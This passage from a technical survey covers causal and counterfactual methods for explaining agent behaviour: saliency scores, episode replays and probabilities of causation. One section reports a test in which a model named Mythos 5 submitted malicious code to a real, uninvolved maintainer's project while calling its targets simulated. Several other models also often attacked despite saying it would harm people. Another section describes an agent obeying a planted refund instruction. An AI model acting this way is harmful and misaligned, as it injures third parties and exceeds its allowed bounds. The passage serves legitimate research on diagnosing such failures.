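where A_i is the action the agent would have taken in the same situation if variable i had been larger by a small amount δ. They repeat the calculation with a decrease and average the two scores.

To find A_i, they need a causal graph that shows which variables affect which. They fit a function for each variable to records of the agent's behaviour, assuming that noise is added to the function's output. They then subtract the fitted value from the observed one to get the noise at that moment, and keep that noise fixed while they change variable i.

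The causal graph matters because changing one part of a state usually changes others. In a simulated farm, an agent considers both humidity and a crop's weight when deciding how much to water it, and humidity also affects the weight. A saliency score is computed by changing only the humidity, so it misses part of humidity's effect and may rely on a state that could never occur. The causal score includes the resulting change in weight, and it is higher for humidity than the saliency score.

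Another example shows how much the scores depend on the graph. A car accelerates towards an obstacle and brakes when the remaining distance falls below a threshold. Its policy uses only the remaining distance, so a saliency score for the distance already travelled is zero. Wang and colleagues give the distance travelled a peak score of 0.502, the same as the remaining distance, because their graph has an arrow from distance travelled to remaining distance. This is reasonable if we want to know what in the world led to the braking. But both distances describe the car's position, and if someone drew the arrow the other way, the distance travelled would score zero again.

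The score works less well when the agent has only a few possible actions. In blackjack, one more point in the player's hand usually doesn't change the decision to draw or stick, so the hand scores zero at most steps even though it is important. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the change in the agent's Q-value, which is the total future reward it expects. But a variable can change the expected reward without affecting the choice. Pests, for example, reduce the harvest whether or not the agent waters the crop.

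They extended the method to earlier time steps by joining copies of the graph end to end. In one blackjack game, earlier actions had less influence on the final decision than recent ones, while the scores for the hand and the dealer's card stayed about the same over time. All four test tasks were simulations with fairly few variables, and they acknowledge that the method may not work well with images. An inaccurate causal model would also bias the scores.

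### Perturbing every action

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random shift to the agent's actions, let the episode play out, and record the total reward. After doing this many times, they fit a causal model with two variables, the total reward Y and a single number Z calculated from all the states and actions in the episode. The model assumes that Y equals a multiple of Z plus a constant and some noise. With this approach, the analyst does not have to draw a detailed graph or guess which moment matters.

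Kekić and colleagues have to learn both how to calculate Z and how to translate a whole series of shifts into one intervention on Z. They judge the translation by interventional consistency, which compares two ways of finding the effect of a series of shifts. The first is to apply the shifts to the real agent, run many episodes, and calculate Z and Y for each. The second is to translate the shifts into an intervention on Z and use the two-variable model to predict Z and Y. If both give the same distribution of Z and Y for every series of shifts, the two-variable model is exactly consistent with the full system. In practice the match is never perfect, so they minimize the average mismatch and call the consistency approximate.

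A single number is not much of an explanation, so they restrict how Z can depend on the episode. Each variable at each time step makes its own contribution, which can rise and fall as its value changes. The analyst can display these contributions as a heatmap. A second heatmap shows which shifts to the actions would raise or lower the reward.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. For each policy, they ran 100 episodes with each of 100,000 different series of shifts, or 10 million episodes in total. The first task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there with a motor too weak to lift it directly. They shifted the first 75 actions and added up the rewards from the remaining steps, up to step 200.

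One pendulum policy was better at swinging clockwise than counterclockwise, which was unexpected because the task is symmetrical and starting positions are equally likely on either side. Slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference in April 2026 report average rewards of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. Rewards in this task are penalties, so a number closer to zero is better. An earlier version of the method, which allowed only linear relationships, did not detect this difference.

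For a second policy, the heatmap suggested that turning the motor more in the negative direction would help. The researchers looked at the episodes and found that the policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction, then swung it through a full turn to recover.

The other task was table tennis, played by a robot arm with eight artificial muscles. The method linked high rewards to swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it came, and low rewards to swinging forward too early. It also indicated that balls were harder to return if they travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. Data from 400 missed balls fit this pattern, since more passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side.

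The causal evidence is stronger for some of these findings than for others. The researchers shifted only the actions, so the heatmap for shifts is the closest to an experimental result. The effect of the pendulum's starting side can also be interpreted causally, because the simulator chooses that side at random. The effect of the timing of the robot's swing is less clear. The random shifts alter the timing somewhat, but a difficult ball could also spoil it and lower the reward for other reasons. Isolating the effect of timing would require changing it while keeping the ball's path the same.

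The size of the shifts is also a compromise. The effects of very small shifts are hard to distinguish from noise, while large shifts change the agent's behavior so much that the results no longer describe the policy in normal use. Kekić and colleagues chose a level just before performance began to drop sharply. Even in simulation, gathering the table-tennis data took about 3,400 hours of processor time, and few people could run 10 million perturbed episodes on a physical robot.

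Kekić and colleagues prove that the reduction is unique, up to scale and an added constant, if noise and shifts add to the variables, the small model matches the full one exactly for every possible shift, and some technical conditions hold. Real experiments test only a finite number of shifts. They conjecture that if the tests leave out part of the range, infinitely many other reductions could fit equally well. They reduce this risk by favouring values of Z that follow a bell curve, which helped in artificial examples with known answers. But this does not guarantee that a heatmap for a real policy is the only one that fits the data.

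### Changing what a language model reads

Analysts can run similar experiments on agents built from language models, which get much of their information as text. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief drove the attack.

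During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers produced a summary for the moment just before the model submitted the code, and added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet's responses so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave the model the same edited summary and asked whether an attack would hurt a real person and break the rules of the test.

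With about four edits to the summary's evidence about the maintainer, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This control shows that changes to the summary could affect what the model did.

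If the judgement the model gave when asked had been causing the attacks, changing that judgement should have made them less common. So the experiment is good evidence against that explanation. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in general, because editing a text doesn't directly set what a model believes. When Mythos 5 attacked, it often wrote that its targets were simulated, and it may have reached a different conclusion during the task than when questioned.

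Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tested, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question, as only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

### What an average leaves out

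When the experimenters kept agent A from the key, it got the reward about half the time. That figure is an average over rooms. In any one room, losing the key either prevented the reward or made no difference, depending on the door. We can check the door here, but often the deciding factor is something nobody recorded, such as whether a lock stuck.

An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. If a shift in the motor's torque keeps the pendulum upright in some episodes and topples it in just as many others, its average effect may be close to zero, even though it determined the result each time. Wang and colleagues therefore did not rely on interventions alone. They point out that an intervention averages over all the values the noise could have had, whereas explaining a particular action requires the values the noise actually had.

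The replays of Mythos 5 have the same limitation. They measure how often the model attacks when it starts from a given summary, but each replay is a new run with its own chance events. Even if an edit had halved the attack rate, we would not know whether it would have stopped the attack in July.

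## Replaying a single episode with one thing changed

To find out whether a change would have made a difference in one particular episode, we have to keep everything about that episode that the change would not have affected, including its luck. Pearl's procedure for this has three steps, which Schulte and Poupart apply to reinforcement learning:

1. Abduction: use what happened in the episode to work out what the noise terms were, or at least how likely each value is.
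2. Intervention: replace the equation for the thing we want to change, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the noise from step 1 and see what comes out.

In the stiff lock example, the noise U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the key turns if U is below 0.9. Suppose the agent could also have oiled the lock, in which case the key turns if U is below 0.95. In one episode the agent doesn't use the oil, and the lock sticks. Would the key have turned in that episode if the agent had oiled the lock?

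Since the lock stuck, U must have been between 0.9 and 1, and every value in that range is equally likely. The intervention sets the oil to "yes", which moves the threshold to 0.95. Half of the range lies below 0.95, so the probability that oil would have opened the door is 0.5.

We could instead put the agent back in front of the lock, make it use the oil, and draw a new value of U. The door would then open 95 per cent of the time. This answer is interventional because U is drawn afresh. It measures how well oil works in general, whereas the 0.5 applies to the attempt that failed. The rerun discards the information that this attempt was unlucky.

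The two figures are consistent. An oiled lock would have opened in all of the 90 per cent of episodes where the dry lock opens, and in half of the other 10 per cent, which gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the 0.5 depends on the assumption that oil only raises the threshold. Other mechanisms with the same success rates would give values from 0.5 to 1.

### What-if and hindsight

Schulte and Poupart separate counterfactual questions that use the outcome as evidence from those that don't. If a is the action the agent took, a′ the imagined action, s the situation and r the reward that followed, then

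- a what-if question asks for P(R_{a′} | s, a)
- a hindsight question asks for P(R_{a′} | s, a, r)

In their football example, a healthy athlete's shot from close range goes in only if the goalkeeper is unwell, which is half the time. Suppose a healthy athlete close to the goal doesn't shoot. If the athlete had shot, the chance of scoring would have been one half, because the decision not to shoot reveals nothing about the goalkeeper. Now suppose the team scores a moment later. That could happen only if the goalkeeper was unwell, so the earlier shot would certainly have gone in.

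Learners who see everything that influences their own actions can also answer what-if questions with ordinary conditional probabilities. They can't answer hindsight questions this way, because the outcome gives information about the noise. In the lock example, the answer to "I didn't use the oil, so what if I had?" is 0.95, but it drops to 0.5 if the question adds that the lock stuck.

An outsider who can't see the athlete's health, such as the coach, needs a causal model even to answer a what-if question. If the coach has just watched the athlete hold back from close range, the athlete must be unwell, so an order to shoot would have had no chance of success, instead of the usual one in four.

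### What the agent does next

After changing one action in an episode, an analyst must either let the agent choose its later actions afresh or keep the original ones.

Suppose agent A is in the key room with the door closed. At step 5 it moves onto the key, then it walks to the door and collects the reward. We replay the episode with the same noise, but at step 5 we make it move to a tile beside the key instead. If it then repeats its recorded moves, it follows the old route one tile off, without the key, and never gets through the door. If we let it choose its later moves, it still needs the key and is next to it, so it picks the key up and collects the reward slightly later. The reward therefore depends on the move at step 5 if we hold the later moves fixed, but not if we let the agent choose them.

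In the SCM, holding the later moves fixed is a much larger intervention, because it replaces the equations for A(6), A(7) and so on as well as the one for A(5). It makes sense for judging a plan that someone will carry out blindly. To learn what a change would have meant for this agent, we should let it choose its later moves, since its ability to recover from a bad move is part of how it behaves. If the agent can choose, an experimenter who wants to find out what would have happened without the key must keep the key away for the whole episode, or the agent will just fetch it later.

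Some methods in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* let a user propose one or more actions and then return control to the agent's policy. A replay must also either keep the other participants' actions fixed or let them respond to the change. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a language model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages unchanged, although a real user might have written something else after reading a different reply.

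### Replaying from a seed

If the agent and the environment are both programs, abduction can be trivial, because the random seed determines all the noise. Déletang and colleagues store the seed with each trajectory, so an analyst can rewind to any step and branch off from there. In the stuck-lock example, the analyst can then recover U and determine whether oil would have opened the lock, which it would have if U was 0.93 but not if it was 0.97.

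However, many programs take random numbers from a single stream, in whatever order they need them. Suppose a guard also wanders around the room, and the seed produces 0.31, 0.97 and 0.42. In the original episode the guard's movement uses 0.31 and the lock uses 0.97, so the lock sticks. In the altered episode the agent takes a shorter route and reaches the lock before the guard moves, so the lock uses 0.31 and opens. The lock opened only because it received a different number, but comparing the two episodes would suggest that the new route opened it. A programmer could reverse the result by swapping two lines of code, without changing how the room works.

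Giving the guard and the lock separate streams prevents this mix-up, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as the same luck. If a detour brings the agent to the lock at step 12 instead of step 10, the lock could use the number for step 12 or the number for the first attempt. The noise term U(t) is indexed by time step, which suggests the number for step 12. But if U represents grit in the lock, the number should stay with the first attempt. The code will run either way, so the analyst has to state what the noise represents.

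In Déletang and colleagues' environments, the seed sets things like objects' starting positions before the agent moves, so altering the episode can't change those random draws. The problem can still arise if the agent chooses its actions partly at random.

Without a seed, an analyst can sometimes estimate the noise from a prediction error. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a planner with a learned model of its environment makes several attempts at the same event. After each attempt, it adds the difference between the actual and predicted results to its next prediction. Wang and colleagues recovered noise in a similar way when they scored the variables in an agent's state. The method works well only if the noise shifts the result by about the same amount whatever the agent does.

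### Two gates

Déletang and colleagues also built an experiment for cases where nobody can rerun the episode. Two identical rooms each have a gate, a red reward and a green reward. At the start, one of the gates, chosen at random, opens, and the episode ends when the agent picks up a reward. An analyst sees an unknown agent take the red reward in the left room and wants to know whether it would also have taken red if the right gate had opened.

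The answer has to come from knowledge of similar agents. The experimenters assumed that every agent prefers either red or green and that both types are equally common. They trained one agent of each type to measure how often it took its preferred colour. The results imply that an agent takes its preferred colour with probability about 0.996, so one that prefers green takes red with probability about 0.004.

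Abduction here means working out which type the agent is:

- P(prefers red | took red) = (0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

The prediction then averages over both types:

- P(would have taken red on the right) = 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 ≈ 0.992

The tiny second product covers an agent that prefers green, took red by mistake and would have made the same mistake on the right.

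This calculation carries the agent's preference over to the imagined episode but redraws its mistakes, so only part of the noise is the same in both episodes. If a mistake in one room always meant a mistake in the other, the probability would be exactly 1. The distinction hardly matters here because the agents rarely make mistakes.

The assumptions about the population matter much more. If only one agent in a hundred preferred red, the answer would fall to about 0.71. If there were a third, equally common type that takes red on the left and green on the right, the answer would be about one half, because the observed episode fits this type as well as it fits an agent that always prefers red.

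Déletang and colleagues credit the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) with the objection that nobody can verify counterfactuals like this one. The left gate opened, and no observation can show what the agent would have done at that moment if the right gate had opened instead. They respond that an analyst with a simulator can reset the episode, open the other gate and watch, which gives the claim an empirical basis. Without a simulator, the analyst needs a reference population of similar agents. If no suitable population exists, Déletang and colleagues accept that we can't make meaningful counterfactual claims.

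Having a reference population weakens Dawid's objection. An analyst can test more agents to check which types exist and how common they are. If the same agent turns up again, the analyst can also see what it does when the right gate opens, which is a good test of whether it prefers red. The 0.992 depends almost entirely on that preference. But the answer about the stiff lock depends on chance in a single attempt. No later attempt can test it, so Dawid's objection applies in full unless someone has recorded the noise and knows the mechanism.

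### Searching for actions that would have helped

Some methods search for a change that would have prevented a failure or raised the reward, rather than working out the effect of a change someone has proposed. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for a few better actions while keeping the noise fixed, using an assumed noise mechanism called a Gumbel-max model.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for action sequences that are similar to the agent's last few actions before a failure but avoid it. It uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate sequences. A sequence counts only if it avoids the failure when the simulator repeats the same chance events. ACTER also tries each sequence under other conditions and favours those that usually work.

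ACTER was tested on a simulated highway, where an agent had crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. It found a way to avoid 89 per cent of the crashes by changing some of the last five actions. The search rejected any alternative that didn't work in the original conditions, and those it kept worked 85 per cent of the time in other conditions.

In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found alternatives for all 62 failures, but their published success rate in other weather is 0.0. The paper doesn't explain this figure, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that harvesting earlier was often enough to save the plant.

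ACTER replaces the whole sequence of actions up to the failure, so the agent never makes a new choice. It also counts the other cars' behaviour as a fixed condition. If those cars repeat their recorded movements, they can't brake when the agent cuts in front of them. It would be more realistic to fix how the other drivers respond and let their movements change.

Gajcin and Dusparic also ran a study with 60 people. One group saw crashes with ACTER's alternative actions, and the other saw only which action to change. When shown new crashes without explanations, the groups identified the right action about equally often (42.6 and 42.2 per cent) and rarely found the right correction (17.0 and 18.5 per cent). Yet people who had seen ACTER's alternatives were more confident that they understood the agent.

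In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) study actions that are quantities, such as insulin doses. They train a new policy to earn more reward than a recorded trajectory while keeping its actions close to the recorded ones. In one example, slightly different doses raise the reward for an hour of a diabetes patient's treatment from 12.8 to 13.7. AIhub's short account of the method, *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), presents it as a way for clinicians and engineers to check an agent's decisions.

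This method starts the new trajectory in the same state as the recorded one but samples new noise for every later step. It can therefore show that a different policy does well from that starting state, but not that the policy would have done better in the recorded episode.

The scoring makes lucky successes even more likely, because the method succeeds if any of 10 attempts beats the original. A policy with a 10 per cent chance of beating it on each attempt would succeed 65 per cent of the time. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the new policy found an improvement in 81 per cent of cases, but rerunning the policy that produced the recorded trajectories did so in 61 per cent. Replays with the same noise would show how much of an improvement comes from the changed actions.

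### Failed runs of language-model agents

In 2026, several researchers used replays to find where language-model agents go wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the agent decided on it one step earlier.

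To find such a step, Shah restores the agent's state just before it, has the model choose again, and lets the run continue to the end. After many repetitions, a lower failure rate suggests that the step mattered. However, the model also chooses again at every later step. Rerunning from a harmless early step can therefore lower the failure rate too, because the agent may choose better at the step that matters.

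Shah chooses the latest step where redrawing still makes a statistically detectable difference. This method found the right step in an artificial three-step model with a known cause, but Shah tested its accuracy only on artificial models. The chosen step can also depend on the number of reruns, since more reruns can reveal smaller effects at later steps.

These reruns use new random numbers, so they show how often the agent would fail if it chose again, not what would have happened in the run that failed. Shah notes that using the same random numbers in both runs would help isolate the effect of one step, but leaves this for future work because it is hard once the texts diverge. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of probabilities, and after one word changes, the same random number is applied to a different list.

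An unchanged run may not repeat exactly on a company's servers, because small rounding differences depend on how many requests the server processes together. In Shah's tests, a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated exactly.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) uses replays during training to work out how much credit each of an agent's decisions deserves. It draws the alternative decision based only on what came before, so each replay tests what would happen under a different decision without using hindsight.

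Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replays to test other models' diagnoses of an agent's failures. They simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed and tended to fail again on new attempts. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. Five times, they restore the exact state before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent continue. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

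The simulated office is deterministic, but the agent makes fresh random choices in every continuation, so the experiment needs a placebo. When the experimenters picked a step at random and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time, so a useless diagnosis would have looked fairly good without the placebo.

Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In one run, the agent failed to send a customer a proper email about compensation. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent succeeded in none, compared with three of five for the placebo.

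Two more models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its success rate from zero to three in five. Five continuations give only a rough estimate, but a run can clearly have more than one step where changing a single action would rescue it. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosed step contained the original mistake.

Canale and Soulis also had four of the models watch the same failing runs live, without telling them how the runs would end. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points with hindsight but only 30.6 points live. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two conditions.

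Older benchmarks check a diagnosis of a failed run against a step that a person or a model has labelled as decisive. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the last step as the decisive one matched these labels 67 to 96 per cent of the time. On failures where a replay confirmed the decisive step, the same rule did little better than chance.

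They used replays to find when success became impossible, rather than what the agent would have done. They examined 596 failed runs by agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. After each change an agent made to the company's database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final result. Only 66 runs (11.1 per cent) contained an action that made success impossible. In the other 530, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, so there was no single wrong action to undo.

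## Measuring whether an action was necessary or sufficient for an outcome

A faithful replay shows whether one change would have altered one episode. If nobody can recover the noise, or if the question is about many episodes at once, the answer has to be a probability. Pearl defined three such probabilities in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely data can determine them. If K is whether the agent takes the key and R is whether it gets the reward, they are:

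- Probability of necessity: PN = P(R_{K=no} = 0 | K = yes, R = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(R_{K=yes} = 1 | K = no, R = 0)
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(R_{K=yes} = 1 and R_{K=no} = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an agent that took the key and got the reward would have missed the reward without the key. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an agent that left the key and got no reward would have got the reward if it had taken the key. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance, across all episodes, that the agent would get the reward with the key and miss it without the key.

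PN and PS are both hindsight questions in Schulte and Poupart's sense, because the outcome is part of the evidence. One equation links the three quantities:

- PNS = P(K = yes, R = 1) × PN + P(K = no, R = 0) × PS

It holds because, in any episode where the reward depends on the key, the agent either takes the key and gets the reward or leaves the key and doesn't get the reward.

PS can be zero even when an agent's success rate is high. Suppose the door is open in nine rooms out of ten and the key doesn't fit the lock. An agent that takes the key gets the reward 90 per cent of the time, but PS is zero because taking the key never turns a failure into a success.

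### The same number under two names

Suppose the agent leaves the key and fails. Saying that leaving the key was necessary for the failure is equivalent to saying that taking it would have been sufficient for success. Both claims are measured by the probability that the agent would have succeeded if it had taken the key, given that it left the key and failed. This probability, P(R_{K=yes} = 1 | K = no, R = 0), is the definition of PS for the key and the reward. In *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, Li and Pearl (2022) use this symmetry to derive the bounds on PS from those on PN by swapping the two actions and the two outcomes.

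The two descriptions match only if there are two possible actions and two possible outcomes. Suppose an agent on a board of tiles has four possible moves, and it moves north and falls into a pit. "Moving north was necessary for the fall" could mean that every other move would have avoided the pit, that at least one would have, or that the agent's second choice would have. Whether moving east would have been sufficient to avoid the pit is a separate question, so the analyst should name the alternative action.

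### A jammed door

Now suppose the door is jammed. The key often frees it, and so does a hard shove without the key. But turning the key sometimes drives the bolt deeper into the frame, so that a door that would have given way to a shove stays shut. An experimenter flips a coin to decide whether the agent has the key. With the key it reaches the reward with probability 0.8, and without it with probability 0.3. (The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is an illustration, not a published result.)

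Every episode belongs to one of four types, depending on what would happen with and without the key. Here are two ways of dividing up the episodes:

| Type of episode | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Succeeds only with the key | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Succeeds only without the key | 0 | 0.2 |
| Fails either way | 0.2 | 0 |

In both mixes, the agent succeeds in 0.8 of episodes with the key (the first two rows) and 0.3 without it (the first and third rows). An experiment that runs each episode either with or without the key therefore can't distinguish the two mixes, however many episodes it includes. But the key never causes the agent to fail in the first mix, while it does so in one episode in five in the second.

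These two mixes are the extremes, so PNS, the share of episodes that succeed only with the key, lies between 0.5 and 0.7. To get PN, we divide PNS by 0.8, the share of episodes with the key that succeed, so PN lies between 0.625 and 0.875. To get PS, we divide PNS by 0.7, the share of episodes without the key that fail, so PS lies between 0.714 and 1.

In the first mix, an agent that had the key and failed would certainly have failed without it too. In the second, it would certainly have succeeded without it. The experiment therefore gives good grounds for crediting the key with most of the successes, but it can't show whether the key caused any of the failures.

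### The bounds of Tian and Pearl

Tian and Pearl turned this reasoning into general formulas. Write p for P(R = 1 | do(K = yes)) and q for P(R = 1 | do(K = no)). If the action was assigned at random, or is unconfounded for some other reason, then

- max(0, p − q) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

and, for an action assigned at random, PN = PNS / p and PS = PNS / (1 − q). They found the limits by linear programming, a method for finding the largest and smallest values of a quantity under a set of linear constraints. Here it searches every mix of types that fits the data. The bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without more data or further assumptions.

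The lower bound on PN can also be written as 1 − q/p, so PN exceeds one half whenever the action more than doubles the chance of the outcome. Courts have often required such a doubling before holding someone responsible for a harm. Tian and Pearl point out that, if there is no confounding, this requirement is a cautious version of the "more probable than not" standard, because PN can exceed one half even when the action does not double the chance.

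If the action always works (p = 1), both limits on PNS equal 1 − q, so the range narrows to a single value. This happens in the idealised key room, where the lock never fails. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a related result to judge the written reasoning steps of language models. It proves that a set of steps guarantees the right answer exactly when its PS is 1, provided there is no confounding and the alternative steps sometimes fail.

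### Two assumptions that give a single value

Most actions sometimes fail, so an analyst who wants a single value for PNS has to make an assumption. The usual one is monotonicity, which means that taking the action never turns a success into a failure. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention". For the jammed door, it rules out episodes that succeed only without the key, which leaves the first mix. PNS is then p − q, the average effect of the key.

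In the idealised room we can safely assume monotonicity, because holding a key can't close an open door. The assumption would be less safe if the episode had a time limit, because the detour to fetch the key might sometimes make the agent miss the reward. Experiments alone can't establish whether monotonicity holds, but Tian and Pearl give a partial test that also uses records of the agent's ordinary behaviour. If monotonicity holds, the agent's ordinary success rate must lie between q and p, though a rate in that range doesn't prove monotonicity. If the agent succeeded in 85 per cent of episodes when left to choose, but only 80 per cent when forced to take the key, the key must sometimes prevent success.

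Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, propose a different assumption. They take what would happen with the key and what would happen without it to be independent once we fix the outcome's other direct causes. If C stands for those other causes, then

- PN = Σ_c P(C = c | K = yes, R = 1) × P(R = 0 | K = no, C = c)

and PS follows in the same way. Every term is an ordinary frequency, so an analyst could estimate PN without an experiment, as long as the records contain each combination that the formula needs.

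If the jammed door's outcome has no other recorded causes, PN is just 1 − q and PS is just p. The two assumptions then give different answers from the same data:

| | No assumption | Monotonicity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| PN | 0.625 to 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| PS | 0.714 to 1 | 0.714 | 0.8 |

Galhotra and Halpern consider independence reasonable when the analyst can observe all the direct causes of the outcome, but acknowledge that it can fail if a hidden factor affects what happens under both actions. In the jammed-door example, that factor could be how badly the door is jammed. The worse the jam, the less likely either the key or a shove is to open the door. The two actions would then have the same outcome in more episodes, and PN would be below 0.7.

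In the stiff lock example from the last section, assuming independence would put the chance that oil would have opened the stuck lock at 0.95, the figure for a fresh attempt. We got 0.5 when we kept the noise, because the bad luck in the failed attempt then carried over to the imagined one. Assuming independence treats that bad luck as irrelevant.

The same assumption matters when a language-model agent is rerun with new random choices, as in Shah's reruns. The success rate after changing a step equals PS for the restored state only if the original run's randomness would not have carried over to the changed run.

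Galhotra and Halpern also warn against applying Pearl's three-step procedure to a table of probabilities instead of a set of equations, a mistake they credit Beckers (2023) with exposing. After a coin has landed heads, the table still gives a probability of one half that it landed heads, because it has no noise term in which to store what we learned.

### Narrower bounds from partial knowledge

An analyst can still narrow the range without assuming monotonicity or independence by measuring something about each episode before the agent acts. Suppose half the doors are lightly jammed and half are badly jammed. On light jams, the agent succeeds with probability 1 with the key and 0.5 without it. On bad jams, those probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.8 and 0.3, but PNS is exactly 0.5 for light jams and between 0.5 and 0.6 for bad ones. Overall PNS therefore lies between 0.5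 and 0.55, whereas the averages alone would allow it to be as high as 0.7.

Qi and Li (2025), in *Causality in the Can*, a study of diet cola and obesity, give the general formula. With p_z and q_z for the success rates among episodes where the measured variable Z has the value z, it is

- Σ_z max(0, p_z − q_z) P(z) ≤ PNS ≤ Σ_z min(p_z, 1 − q_z) P(z)

This version requires that Z account for any confounding and that the action not affect Z. So Z could include the state of the door at the start, but not whether the door opened later.

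Analysts rarely have all the relevant variables in one dataset, or a complete diagram of what affects what. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) adapts the linear programme to use whatever data and causal knowledge are available. For example, if one log records the door and another records the agent's starting position, each adds constraints to the programme. The method also handles more than two actions and outcomes, and it can use a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome.

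They tested the new method on randomly generated distributions, 1,000 for each setting. With six measured variables, the average width of the range for PNS was 0.397 using none of them, 0.325 using the best single variable, and 0.317 using the new method to combine all six. With one confounder and one mediator, the average width was 0.283 using neither, 0.242 using the confounder alone, and 0.231 using both. Most of the narrowing came from a single variable, and the ranges were often still wide.

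The mediator also makes the problem harder to solve because the constraints are no longer linear. Xie and Li caution that the solver may settle on a local optimum. The reported range could then exclude the true extreme and look more precise than it is.

### When the agent chooses for itself

So far a coin has decided who gets the key, but an agent normally decides for itself, perhaps using information that the analyst can't see. Experiments alone then put no limits on PN or PS for the agent's own choices, because both depend on when the agent acts as well as on what the action does. Records of the agent's behaviour alone put no limits on them either, but Tian and Pearl show that combining the two kinds of data can limit them.

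Suppose the agent can hear how badly the door is jammed. In 100 ordinary episodes, it takes the key 50 times and gets the reward in 45 of them. It leaves the key the other 50 times and gets the reward in 25. The coin-flip experiment showed that about 30 episodes in 100 would succeed without the key. The agent left the key in 25 of these, so it took the key in the other 5. At most 5 of the 45 successes with the key would therefore have happened without it, so PN is at least 40/45, or about 0.89. PN could be as high as 1, because those 5 might all be episodes in which the agent took the key and failed.

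In general, the bounds are

- max(0, [P(R = 1) − q] / P(K = yes, R = 1)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [1 − q − P(K = no, R = 0)] / P(K = yes, R = 1))
- max(0, [p − P(R = 1)] / P(K = no, R = 0)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, [p − P(K = yes, R = 1)] / P(K = no, R = 0))

The whole range for PN, 0.89 to 1, is higher than the range for a randomly assigned key, even though the door and the key haven't changed, because the agent takes the key mostly when it needs it. Someone who had only the records and treated them as an experiment would calculate 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44, half the true minimum.

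PS now lies between 0.4 and 1. If the key never does harm, PN is exactly 0.89 and PS is exactly 0.4. PS is lower than the 0.714 for a randomly assigned key because this agent already takes the key in many of the episodes where it would help, so the key would not have prevented a larger share of its remaining failures.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, a later paper on the role of observational data, Li and Pearl (2022) analyse a simulated vaccine trial. In the trial, 53 per cent of people stay healthy with the vaccine and 48 per cent without it, so PNS, here the share of people who would stay healthy only if vaccinated, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.52. Adding records of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated, of whom only 20 per cent stayed healthy, narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective because PNS is at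 least 0.33. But the average benefit is just 5 percentage points, so between 28 and 36 per cent of people would fall ill only if vaccinated. A high PNS therefore shows that an action matters in many cases, but doesn't show that it does more good than harm.

Such records are most useful when both experimental success rates are near one half. In another example, where the rates are 0.1 and 0.9, the expected increase in the lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is only 0.01.

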